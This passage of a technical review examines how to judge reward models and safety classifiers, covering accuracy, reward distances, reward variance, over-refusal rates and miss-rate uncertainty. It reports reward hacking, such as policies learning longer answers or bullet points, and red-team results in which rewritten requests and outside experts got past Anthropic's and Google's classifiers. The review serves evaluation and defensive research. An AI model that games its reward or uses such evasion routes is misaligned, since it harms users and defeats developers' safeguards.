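How well accuracy predicted the results also depended on the test responses. Accuracy predicted best-of-N results most closely when the test paired middling responses with poor ones. For PPO, pairs of excellent and middling responses worked best, probably because PPO pushes the policy further towards responses that score highly. Testing five responses per prompt instead of two also improved the predictions slightly. Calibration error, measured on how confidently a reward model prefers one response to another, was almost unrelated to the results.

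### What accuracy would predict if errors were random

Wen and colleagues also work out what should happen in the simplest case, known as regressional Goodhart. Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. In the regressional version, the reward model's score *r* is the true reward *r*\* plus independent random noise *z*:

$$r = r^* + z$$

A very high score is then likely to be partly luck. If the true reward and the noise are both normally distributed around zero, with variances *σ*<sub>r</sub>² and *σ*², the expected true reward of a response that scores *c* is

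$$\mathbb{E}[r^* \mid r = c] = d\,c, \qquad d = \frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2 + \sigma^2}$$

Here *d* is the share of the score that reflects real quality. Accuracy depends on the same two variances, because the reward model misorders two responses when the difference in their noise outweighs the difference in their true rewards. Wen and colleagues calculate the relationship numerically, but a standard result for normal variables also gives an exact formula. For an accuracy *a* of at least 50%,

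$$d = \cos^2(\pi a)$$

When a reward model is 60% accurate, only about 10% of the amount by which a response scores above average is expected to be a true gain. The share rises to 50% at 75% accuracy and 90% at 90% accuracy. For example, if optimisation finds a response that scores 4 points above average on a reward model with 75% accuracy, the expected true gain is 2 points.

The experiments showed that this explanation is incomplete. If it were complete, accuracy would be enough to choose a reward model. Equally accurate models would retain the same share of their scores, and choosing higher-scoring responses would never lower the true reward on average. But some reward models were far from the expected curve. With one golden model, the true reward barely declined as best-of-N selection became stronger, but with another it fell noticeably for nearly all the imperfect models.

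Independent noise can't explain such a fall. The errors must depend on the response, for example because the reward model gives very high scores to a certain kind of bad response. Two reward models can make the same number of errors on a test set even if only one of them makes errors that push the policy toward bad responses.

### Whether a reward model can be too accurate

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) report in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that moderately accurate reward models produced the best policies. They used PPO to train three sizes of T5, an older language model, to answer questions, with reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness. They varied accuracy by taking reward models from different points in training, so that the factuality models, for example, ranged from 64% to 77% accuracy. For all three qualities, the best policy was trained with a reward model whose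 accuracy was in the middle of the range.

This is weak evidence that accuracy itself does harm. The researchers judged the policies with other reward models, which were 70% to 78% accurate, hardly better than the best ones used in training. With many reward models to compare and noisy results, the top policy will often come from one that isn't the most accurate, even if accuracy helps on average. The experiments also used only one dataset and one reward model design.

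The proposed explanation varies by task. For relevance and completeness, the reward model that produced the best policy gave more varied rewards than the most accurate one, but for factuality it gave less varied rewards. The next section covers *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), which examines how else equally accurate reward models can differ when used to train a policy.

### Newer reward models and agents

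Newer reward models often write out their reasoning before they choose a response. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two of these models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, with almost the same accuracy on pairs from RewardBench 2 (87.9% and 88.5%). They used each to train a Qwen3-8B policy in the same way. Rewards rose steadily in both runs, but on outside tests the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

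A reward model can choose the better response for the wrong reason. In one example, a user's presentation went badly, and a reward model correctly prefers a comforting reply, but its reason is the reply's bullet points. A policy trained on that preference could learn to write bullet points instead of comforting the user. On RewardBench 2, 36.7% of RRM-32B's correct choices came with reasoning that missed the real difference between the responses, compared with 20.1% for Qwen3-14B.

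Lai and colleagues then trained reward models to give the right reason as well as the right verdict, and report that this produced better policies. Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference reasons and checked the answers against them, so the measure depends heavily on one model's judgement. The reasons a reward model writes may also differ from what determined its verdict.

Other recent work also finds that benchmark scores are not enough to predict how good the trained policy will be. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), larger reward models produced better policies, but a higher RewardBench score did not necessarily mean a better result on a test of chat ability. The policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise its reward by writing longer answers. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) finds that well-calibrated reward models also tend to be accurate on RewardBench 2,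 though the two rankings don't match exactly.

Specialised benchmarks may better predict the trained policy for their own uses. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can recognise what a particular user wants when both responses are of good general quality. The best model reached 75.94% accuracy. Ma, Gao and colleagues report that scores on their benchmark correlate more strongly with best-of-N and PPO results than scores on earlier benchmarks of this kind do. Part of that advantage may come from using the same personal criteria to build the benchmark and to judge the policies.

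For counselling conversations, *PRMB* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.70 with best-of-N results, compared with 0.63 for RewardBench 2. The p-values, 0.036 and 0.067, imply that the study tested only about nine reward models, too few to show which benchmark predicts those results better. The study also judged responses by their similarity to a real counsellor's reply, so a good response that took a different approach could score badly.

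Benchmarks for agents have to judge sequences of actions. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) asks reward models to compare whole attempts at a task, including how well the agent plans, recovers from errors and refuses when it should. *ToolPRMBench* (2026) tests reward models that score each step an agent takes with its tools, and compares the scores with results from a search guided by the reward model. This search is closer to best-of-N sampling than to RLHF, so a good result would not show how an agent would behave after training on the reward model's scores.

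## Why some reward model errors do great harm and others none

Suppose a policy can answer a prompt in 1,000 ways, all equally likely, with true values from 1 for the worst response to 1,000 for the best. Reward model A puts the worst response first but ranks the rest perfectly. It gets 99.8% of pairs right, because only the 999 pairs that include the worst response are wrong. Reward model B ranks the top 500 perfectly but puts the bottom 500 in random order below them. It gets about 87.5% of pairs right.

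If a developer scores all 1,000 responses and keeps the top one, A picks the worst response and B picks the best. Best-of-N sampling usually looks at far fewer. With 16 samples, the worst response turns up in only 1.6% of draws, and A chooses perfectly in the rest. B's errors matter only when all 16 samples come from the bottom half, about once in 74,000 draws. The table shows the average regret, measured against the best response in the sample:

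| Responses sampled | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 20.9 |
| 4 | 3 | 9.3 |
| 16 | 15 | 0.003 |
| 100 | 99 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 999 | 0 |

Reward model A is better than B for up to five samples and worse for six or more. The harm an error does therefore depends on how hard the developer optimises the score.

Best-of-N selection makes a response about *N q*<sup>*N*−1</sup> times as likely if it scores higher than a share *q* of the policy's responses. With 16 samples, the top-scoring response becomes 16 times as likely, one at the 90th percentile 3.3 times as likely, and one at the median 0.0005 times as likely. Errors near the top of the ranking therefore have nearly all the effect on which response is selected.

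### Distances between reward functions

Training a policy with every candidate reward model takes a lot of compute, and a bad result may come from the training run rather than the reward. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) therefore compares a learned reward directly with the true one. The paper studies agents that take a sequence of actions, for example to get through a maze.

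Their measure, EPIC, ignores two kinds of difference that never change which policy is best. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number is one. The other is potential shaping, which adds a bonus when the agent enters a state and takes it back when the agent leaves. After removing any shaping, EPIC calculates the correlation *ρ* between the two rewards over a chosen set of situations:

$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

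Equivalent rewards have a distance of 0 and opposite ones a distance of 1. For environments with finitely many states and actions, Gleave and colleagues prove that optimising the learned reward instead of the true one costs at most

$$\text{regret} \le \frac{16\,K\,\lVert R \rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}$$

Here ‖*R*‖₂ is the size of the true reward, and *γ* is the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. *K* accounts for poor coverage, so it has to be large if the optimised policies spend much more time in some situation than the chosen set does.

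If the 1,000 responses count equally and the reward models' scores are evenly spaced, the distance is 0.05 for A and 0.25 for B. EPIC therefore ranks A above B, as accuracy does. The bound still holds, but only because *K* is 1,000. *K* is that large because a policy that always gives one response gives it 1,000 times as often as the uniform set does. The bound therefore does not rule out any regret that is possible in the example.

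Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage to expose this weakness. An agent has to go around a wall to reach a goal. Mirage equals the true reward everywhere except near one distant spot, where it pays more than the goal does. They measured its distance from the true reward in the situations that random exploration reached, and compared it with two rewards learned from data:

| Reward used for training | EPIC distance, random exploration | EPIC distance, random and expert runs | Average return of the trained policy |
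|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.0001 | 0.00004 | −5.2 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

On data from random exploration, Mirage appeared closer to the true reward than either learned reward did, yet it produced a far worse policy. A low average error on test data therefore does not guarantee low regret after optimisation. Adding an expert's runs revealed the problem, because the mix of random and expert behaviour reached the distant spot.

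*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) proves a tighter connection between reward distance and regret. It defines regret as the most harm that a change of policy favoured by the learned reward could do, as a share of the gap between the best and worst possible policies. A small STARC distance guarantees low regret, and a large one guarantees substantial regret. EPIC provides neither guarantee for regret defined this way. The proofs assume finitely many states and actions. In a test on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, a STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, compared with 0.778 for EPIC.

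Different distances in the STARC family can rank reward models differently. The version that uses ordinary Euclidean distance gives 0.11 for A and about 0.5 for B. A version that uses the largest single discrepancy gives 2 for A and at most 1 for B, which matches what happens under full optimisation. Both satisfy the theorems because the constants in the guarantees can grow with the number of responses. In the random environments, the version that adds up absolute discrepancies did better than the Euclidean one, with a correlation of 0.873. A developer worried about one disastrous response might still prefer the version that uses the largest discrepancy.

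Estimates of the distance between rewards can also be far off when they are based on samples. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between two equivalent rewards, whose true distance is zero, and 1.71 between opposite rewards. The estimates still ranked all the rewards they compared in the expected order.

Using these distances to judge a reward model requires the true reward, which nobody has for human preferences. Gleave and colleagues suggest using a reward model trained on a large human dataset as a stand-in. The guarantees also cover only where optimisation could end up, not how a policy gets there. Dividing every reward by a thousand leaves both distances at zero, although it may make training much slower.

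### Accurate scores that teach slowly

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* examines this problem of speed. Its main quantity is reward variance, which measures how widely a reward model spreads its scores over the responses a policy is likely to write. For two responses *y* and *y*′ drawn from the policy,

$$\text{reward variance} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(y) - r(y'))^2\big]$$

Suppose a policy writes a good response half the time and a bad one half the time. One reward model scores them 0.9 and −0.9, and a second scores them 0.01 and −0.01. Both are perfectly accurate, but the variance of the scores is 0.81 for the first model and 0.0001 for the second. In the simplest kind of policy, which adjusts each response separately, the preference for the good response initially grows 90 times as fast with the first model.

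The researchers prove that raising the true reward by a given amount takes time at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance to a thousandth of its value makes this minimum time ten times as long. The proof covers language models that write one token at a time, but it assumes exact gradients and very small training steps.

They also prove that, for the simple policy that adjusts each response separately, a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than one that gets almost every pair wrong. With 1,000 responses, the inaccurate one may get only 0.2% of pairs right. Like A in reverse, it scores one excellent response far above the rest and gets nearly every other pair wrong.

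Multiplying the scores to increase their variance doesn't reliably help, because it also magnifies the noise in the gradients, which are estimated from samples. In preliminary experiments, rescaling didn't change the trends.

The main experiment trained a Pythia language model with 2.8 billion parameters. An existing reward model, ArmoRM, stood in for true human preferences. The researchers trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They made a sixth by squeezing ArmoRM's scores together without changing their order:

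| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% policy's own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed ArmoRM | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM (true reward) | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

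After one pass through the prompts, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true reward, while accuracy, averaged over both kinds of response, correlated at −0.40. An average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation, at 0.94. These figures come from six reward models, one of which the researchers built to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlation for accuracy is partly a result of the design.

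In the first couple of passes, an imperfect reward model could raise the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. With longer training, gains from imperfect reward models levelled off sooner and sometimes reversed. The best choice of reward model might therefore depend on how long the developer plans to train. The table also shows a risk in testing on other systems' responses. The reward model trained only on UltraFeedback had the highest accuracy of the five on that dataset, but the lowest on the responses it would score during training.

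### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, work out what individual errors do to a policy during training:

| Error | Usual effect |
|---|---|
| A bad response gets a higher score than the best one | Harmful: the policy can learn to give the bad response |
| A bad response that the policy often writes gets a middling score | Harmful: the policy can get stuck on it |
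| A response gets a wrong score that is below the policy's starting average | Benign, unless it is the best response |
| A response that the policy almost never writes gets a wrong score | Benign |
| A mediocre response that is more common than the best one gets a low score | Beneficial: the policy avoids getting stuck on it |

A's error is the first kind in the table. B's are benign, because they all concern responses that score below average.

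The reason lies in how training changes a response's logit, the number that a softmax function converts into a probability. If learning about one response doesn't affect the others, the logit changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\text{logit}(y) = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - V\big)$$

where *π*(*y*) is the probability of the response, *r*(*y*) is its score and *V* is the average score of the policy's responses. Common responses therefore change fastest, and a response rises only if it scores above average.

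In one of Shang and colleagues' experiments, the best response has a reward of 1 and a starting probability of 5%. A mediocre response has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 50%, and three bad responses with rewards of −1 share the remaining 45%. The average reward, *V*, is therefore zero. The mediocre response's logit rises at a rate of 0.4 and the best one's at 0.05, so the best response initially becomes less likely. By the time the mediocre response has a probability of 98% and the best one 1%, *V* is 0.78 and the best response's logit is rising at a rate of 0.002.

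Suppose the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response a score of −1. The average reward is then −0.9 at the start, and only the best response scores above it, so that response becomes more likely from the first step. This error speeds up learning even though it lowers the initial reward variance from 0.82 to 0.19. Although low variance guarantees slow learning, learning can also be slow when variance is high.

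Shang and colleagues prove that the mediocre response can delay training by any amount if the best response is rare enough at the start. If the best response starts with probability *p*, training takes time at least proportional to *p*<sup>−14/13</sup> with the correct scores and at most proportional to *p*<sup>−1</sup> with the error. These exponents are close, so making the best response a thousand times rarer raises the ratio between the two bounds by a factor of only 1.7, though the real difference in training time may be larger.

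The theory covers a single prompt, exact gradients, small steps and a linear softmax policy, which is much simpler than a language model. The effect of an error also depends on how similar the responses are. If the best response resembles the mediocre one, learning to give the mediocre one can help the policy reach the best, so giving the mediocre one a low score may do harm. But if learning the mediocre response makes the best one less likely, the policy may never reach the best one.

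The guarantee about rare responses also weakens quickly as training continues, because it holds only if the wrongly scored responses start with a probability below a limit that shrinks exponentially with training time. In the theory's units, and with features of length one, training for two units instead of one makes this limit about 22,000 times smaller. The rare flattering phrase in the previous section could therefore be harmless in a short run but come to dominate the model's output in a long one.

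An experiment by Shang and colleagues supports the idea that mediocre responses can trap a policy. They trained the language model Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two constraints in each response, such as starting with a verb. One scheme gave half a point for each constraint satisfied, and the other gave points only when a response satisfied both. When one constraint was much easier at the start, the half-point scheme could lead the policy to learn only that constraint, while the all-or-nothing scheme could teach both. But the all-or-nothing scheme succeeded in only about half of the runs, and in the rest the policy learned neither constraint. With other pairs of constraints, the half-point scheme worked well even when one was much harder at the start.

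### Accuracy that leaves out harmless errors

Shang and colleagues use the theory to adjust ranking accuracy. For each prompt, let *y*<sup>+</sup> be the preferred response and *y*<sub>k</sub><sup>−</sup> the worse ones. Harm-aware accuracy is the share of prompts for which

$$\max_k r(y_k^-) < \max\{r(y^+),\ \bar V\}$$

Here *V̄* is the average score of ten responses that the policy writes to the same prompt. Ordinary accuracy compares the worse responses' scores only with the preferred response's score, *r*(*y*<sup>+</sup>). Suppose *V̄* is 2.0, the preferred response scores 1.0 and a worse one scores 1.5. Ordinary accuracy counts an error, but harm-aware accuracy doesn't, because training will tend to make both responses less likely. If the worse response scored 2.5, both measures would count an error.

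The adjustment can discount harmful errors. If the preferred response is the best the policy could give, a below-average score discourages the policy from giving it. Like ordinary accuracy, the metric also does not account for how severe an error is.

To test the metric, Shang and colleagues trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models. They took the prompts from UltraFeedback and used ArmoRM as the true reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and were sometimes negative. Giving more weight to responses that the policy was likely to write didn't consistently help.

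Their published results also make it possible to calculate selection regret for each metric. The table gives it as a share of the best available improvement:

| Policy | Accuracy on training prompts | Harm-aware accuracy on training prompts | Accuracy on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 25.7% | 0% | 28.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 17.7% | 0% | 23.9% |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | 16.0% | 22.4% | 24.6% |
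| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 3.1% | 3.1% | 6.4% |

Harm-aware accuracy ranked the best reward model first for both Llama policies, but by narrow margins. The researchers measured accuracy on 500 training prompts, and for the larger Llama model the top two reward models were two prompts apart. If their order had been reversed, the selection regret would have been 25.7% instead of zero. For OLMo, a single prompt separated the top two.

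RewardBench 2 was the worst guide for all four policies, even though ArmoRM also supplied its preference labels. Its prompts differ from those used in training, which may explain part of its disadvantage. Shang and colleagues found similar patterns with a different true reward and with a GPT model as the judge.

### Why a reward model has no single cost

One of the 13 reward models, internlm2-1_8b-reward, ranked 82.8% of the training pairs correctly, but its effect depended heavily on the policy:

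| Policy | Change in true reward | Place among 13 reward models |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | +0.281 | 1st |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | +0.220 | 13th |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −1.945 | 13th |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | −0.969 | 13th |

The GPT judge preferred the trained 1B Llama model's answers to the original's in only 0.9% of comparisons. Harm-aware accuracy did not clearly predict this collapse, since for that policy it ranked internlm2 above four reward models that produced good results. RewardBench 2 did rank internlm2 second from last, at 46.7%, but the reward model it ranked last, RM-Gemma-2B, produced the second-largest improvement for both the 3B Llama model and OLMo.

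The results can also vary between runs. When Shang and colleagues trained the 1B Llama model with internlm2 on prompts from a different dataset, the average change over three runs was −0.689, with a standard deviation of 0.924.

A developer can estimate the harm from a safety classifier's miss before choosing a model. With a reward model, the total harm from an error is the harm a response does each time multiplied by how much more often the policy gives that response because of the error. The harm per response may be the same everywhere, but the change in frequency depends on the policy, the training method and the amount of training.

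The penalty that keeps a policy close to its starting point shows how large this effect can be. If *β* is the strength of the penalty and *π*₀ is the starting policy, the best possible policy under the reward model gives each response with a probability proportional to

$$\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

If an error adds two points to a bad response's score, it makes that response 7.4 times as likely relative to any other response when *β* is 1, and about 485 million times as likely when *β* is 0.1. These factors could serve as weights in a cost-based score, but only if training reached that optimum. In practice training often stops earlier, and the results on reward variance and mediocre responses show that the path training takes can matter as much as the optimum itself.

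A reward model can also work for the policy trained alongside it and fail for a new one. In Gleave and colleagues' maze, an adversarial method trained two rewards together with the policies that used them. Those policies had average returns of −5.4 and −5.1, about as good as policies trained on the true reward. New policies trained from scratch on the same two rewards averaged −27.3 and −30.7. McKinney, Duan and colleagues, in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, study the same kind of failure in other simulated tasks.

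A score that weights errors by how often the starting policy produces each response also goes out of date as training makes rare responses common. A developer who wants to weight errors by the harm they do therefore has to keep collecting and judging new responses as the policy changes.

A trained policy may behave well even though its reward model contains an error that could do harm later. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks A first but puts C ahead of B. As long as A is available, the agent chooses it and the error does no harm. If A becomes unavailable after deployment, the agent chooses C, the outcome the user likes least.

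## Safety classifiers, where harms are rare and refusals are common

A safety classifier can miss a harmful request, which may help someone with a weapon or a cyberattack, or flag a harmless one and leave a legitimate user without an answer. It also uses computing power on every request, including the vast majority that are harmless. Developers can measure refusals and computing use on real traffic, but they see so few harmful requests that they know much less about what the classifier misses.

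### What Anthropic's classifiers catch and refuse

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's first classifiers designed to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A language model generates the training examples, guided by a written list of allowed and forbidden topics called the "constitution". One classifier checks the user's request, and another checks the assistant's response as it is being written.

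About 183 people spent an estimated 4,700 hours attacking a prototype safety classifier system. None found an attack that got the model to answer all ten target questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. A later version, focused on chemical weapons, blocked over 95% of automated attacks, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It raised the refusal rate on 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

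*Constitutional Classifiers++* compares this design with three successors. In the table, a serious failure is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. The intervals follow from the counts if failures occur independently.

| System | Extra computing (previous generation = 100) | Refusals in production | Serious failures found | Failures per million test queries (95% interval) |
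|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 18.7 (10 to 32) |
| One classifier that reads request and response together | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 | 8.8 (1 to 32) |
| Two stages, small classifier first | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 (3 to 21) |
| Two stages, probe first | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 (0.1 to 28) |

The last system starts with an activation probe, which adds almost no computation because the model computes its activations anyway. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The drop in computation is too large to doubt, but the improvement in robustness is less certain. If the last system and the previous generation had the same true failure rate, a gap at least this favourable to the last system would still arise by chance about 15% of the time.

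The system with the probe refuses 140 more requests per million than the other two-stage system but needs an eighth of the computing. If the previous generation added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, as in the 2025 paper, the saving is about 5.8% of that cost. That saving outweighs the extra refusals unless each one costs as much as running the model for about 400 requests.

Nearly all the refusals are probably errors. If one request in 100,000 were harmful, at least 98% of the requests the last system refuses would be harmless, even if it caught every harmful one.

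### Why F1 and AUROC can pick the wrong classifier

Researchers usually compare open guard models, which are safety classifiers anyone can download, by F1. *TRACE* calls F1 a reliable indicator of correct safety judgements. *Poly-Guard* (2025), another benchmark, reports F1 alongside the catch rate and false alarm rate, but omits measures that need a score for each case because many commercial classifiers return only a verdict. *TWGuard* (2026), a study of classifiers adapted to a local language, also reports the false alarm rate, because its developers found in deployment that false alarms annoyed users and raised maintenance costs.

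F1 depends on the base rate, so it can rank classifiers differently in tests and in use. Suppose half the requests in a test are harmful. Classifier G catches 95% of them and flags 5% of the harmless ones, for an F1 of 95%. Classifier H catches 70% and flags 0.1%, for an F1 of 82%. Now suppose a service receives a million requests, of which ten are harmful. On average, G catches 9.5 of the ten and refuses 50,000 harmless requests, while H catches seven and refuses 1,000. G is the better choice only if missing one harmful request is worse than refusing 19,600 harmless ones. On the service's traffic, F1 would be 0.04% for G and 1.4% for H, which reverses the ranking, but neither ranking takes into account how much worse a miss is than a mistaken refusal.

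AUROC avoids this problem but gives very little weight to the low false alarm rates that a service can accept. Rates below 0.1% can contribute at most 0.001 to the AUROC. A classifier with an AUROC of 0.999 could therefore catch nothing harmful at any false alarm rate below 0.1%.

*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem with accuracy in tests of classifiers that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Reasoning generally raised accuracy, but at a false alarm rate of 1%, it cut one fine-tuned classifier's average catch rate over nine tests from 40.0% to 13.8%. The reasoning pushed scores towards 0 or 100%, even when the verdict was wrong. In one example, the score for a harmless request rose from 9% to 99% as the reasoning went on. No threshold can separate a mistaken score of 99% from a correct one. Combining the scores produced with and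 without reasoning kept the higher accuracy and recovered the catch rate at low false alarm rates.

### The cost ratio behind a false alarm limit

Many developers now compare catch rates at a fixed low false alarm rate, such as Anthropic's limit of 0.1% on WildChat. Sharma and colleagues set several limits for the 2025 version, including a rise of at most 0.5 percentage points on longer WildChat conversations and at most 5 points on OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that models tend to refuse. This method compares classifiers at thresholds a service might use, and developers can apply it without agreeing on a cost ratio.

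The choice of limit still implies a cost ratio. The table uses the catch rates that Chegini and colleagues report for the classifier with reasoning, and assumes that one request in 100,000 is harmful:

| False alarm rate | Catch rate | Extra false alarms per extra catch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13.8% | 7,200, compared with no classifier |
| 3% | 32.2% | 10,900, compared with the 1% limit |
| 5% | 46.0% | 14,500, compared with the 3% limit |

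A developer who chose 1% from these options would be acting as if a miss were as bad as 7,200 to 10,900 false alarms. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, the same choice would equate a miss with only 72 to 109 false alarms. Using one limit for every kind of harm therefore treats a miss as worse when the harm is rarer, which makes sense for biological weapons but not for a rare minor offence.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google put weights on the errors instead. They developed probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the ones Google deployed. They chose each probe's threshold by giving the false alarm rate on ordinary requests a weight of 50 and the miss rate a weight of 5. Because these weights apply to rates, a single miss still counts for much more than a single false alarm when attacks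 are rare. If one request in 100,000 is an attack, a one-point rise in the false alarm rate affects about 100,000 times as many requests as a one-point rise in the miss rate, so the weights treat one miss as equal to about 10,000 false alarms.

The weights also affect the classifiers' ranking. Kramár and colleagues describe using the same weights to rank the finished classifiers, but their published totals fit a weight of 2 on misses. With a weight of 5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large model prompted to act as a classifier, falls from second place to fourth, and one of the probes rises from fourth to second. Publishing the ranking over a range of cost ratios, as with the bounded scores described earlier, would show readers how much it depends on the weights.

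A threshold may also stop producing the intended false alarm rate. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) studies what happens when developers update a model but keep the old threshold for the probe that reads it. It measures the false alarm rate at that threshold before and after the update, because AUROC can't detect a change in that rate. It also counts how many of the 250 safe prompts the probe flags in XSTest, an over-refusal test. One flagged prompt is 0.4% of those 250, so XSTest is too small to check a limit of 0.1%.

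### What 300 tests leave unknown

Misses are harder to measure than refusals, and they do more harm. Suppose a classifier catches all 300 harmful requests in a test. If its true miss rate were *m*, the chance of this would be (1 − *m*)<sup>300</sup>, which is 5% when *m* is about 1%. The test therefore rules out miss rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but it can't rule out lower ones.

If one request in 100,000 is harmful and a miss is as bad as 10,000 false alarms, a miss rate of 1% adds this much to the cost of an average request:

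$$0.01 \times \frac{1}{100{,}000} \times 10{,}000 = 0.001$$

That is as bad as a false alarm rate of 0.1%, which is twice the refusal rate of Anthropic's system with the probe. The misses that the test couldn't rule out might therefore do more harm than all the measured refusals.

This can change which classifier a developer should prefer. Suppose one classifier refuses 0.05% of harmless requests and misses nothing in 300 tests, while another refuses 0.10% and misses nothing in 3,000. The first has the lower measured cost, but its total cost could be as high as that of a 0.15% false alarm rate, compared with 0.11% for the second. The uncertainty also grows with the harm a miss would do. If a miss were as bad as 100,000 false alarms, a classifier that missed nothing in 300 tests could still have a cost from misses equal to that of a 1% false alarm rate.

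Automated testing makes it easy to run thousands of tests, but many of them may be variations on the same few requests. Sharma and colleagues tested their later classifiers with 5,681 automated attacks, all aimed at ten questions. In their earlier test with human attackers, the number of successful reports ranged from four on the most resistant question to over 30 on the most vulnerable. Even if testers try many versions of each question, the miss rate on ten questions could be quite different from the rate on ten others.

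Testers can learn more from a limited number of tests by grouping harmful requests by severity and testing enough of each group. Suppose one request in 100,000 seeks help with a moderate harm, where a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, and one in ten million seeks help with a catastrophe, where a miss is as bad as a million false alarms. If 300 harmful test requests followed the mix in real traffic, about three would concern catastrophes. Even if the classifier caught all three, its miss rate for catastrophes could be as high as 63% at 95% confidence, which would be as bad as a 6.3% false alarm rate. With 150 tests of each kind, catching every catastrophic request would lower that limit to about 2%, which would be as bad as a 0.2% false alarm rate. Developers should publish the number of tests, the number of misses and a confidence interval for each group, because a single average could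 hide a high miss rate for catastrophes.

Testers also have to decide how detailed an answer must be to count as a miss. In the attack on Anthropic's prototype, nine reports contained answers to more than six of the ten questions if an answer needed only half the detail of an unprotected model's. None contained answers to more than five if the answers had to match the unprotected model's detail.

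The harm from several misses may not be the sum of their separate harms either. Sharma and colleagues model a weapons project as a series of steps, each with a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer. If ten steps are necessary and the chances are independent, an attacker gets all ten answers only 0.6% of the time. But if one attack works on every question, success at one step makes success at the others much more likely. Anthropic therefore looks for attacks that work across most questions instead of counting isolated misses.

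### Attackers change the requests

Attackers learn from refusals and try something else, so the miss rate on a fixed test set can be lower than the miss rate in real use. Kramár and colleagues' selected probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash each missed 8.58% of ordinary attack requests. But the probe missed 42% of requests that another model had rewritten to make them harder to detect, while Flash missed 21%.

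Averages over several kinds of attack can be misleading for the same reason. The probe missed an average of 16.5% across the five kinds tested, but attackers can keep using whichever kind works best. The highest miss rate may therefore be a better estimate of what the classifier will miss in use.

The base rate also changes, and the harm from misses changes with it. If a weakness becomes widely known, more people may try to exploit it, and each may try many times, which raises their chance of eventually succeeding. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 63%. A strong classifier may instead lead attackers to give up or go elsewhere, so two classifiers on the same service could face different base rates.

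New testers can find weaknesses that an earlier group missed. In Anthropic's paid programme, nobody found an attack that made the first two-stage system answer every target question in detail. *Constitutional Classifiers++* notes that experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. A cost estimate for a safety classifier therefore needs a date and a description of who tested the classifier, and developers have to repeat the tests as attacks change.

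### Researchers who get refused

Classifiers refuse some users more often than others. If one request in 1,000 comes from a biologist and the classifier refuses half of those and nothing else, its overall refusal rate is 0.05%. By that measure, this classifier would look as convenient as Anthropic's production system.

Several results suggest that refusals of harmless requests are concentrated in subjects such as security and chemistry. Kramár and colleagues tested their probe on harmless security requests, such as questions about past breaches and requests to check code for weaknesses. It flagged 6.7% of them, compared with 0.7% of ordinary coding requests. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 14.1% of the security requests and 0.3% of the coding requests. The security percentages are consistent with a test of only 149 requests, so the exact rates are uncertain. Sharma and colleagues found that refusals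 rose more on chemistry questions than on general traffic. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than a separate classifier did, even though the researchers had set both to refuse 0.1% of WildChat.

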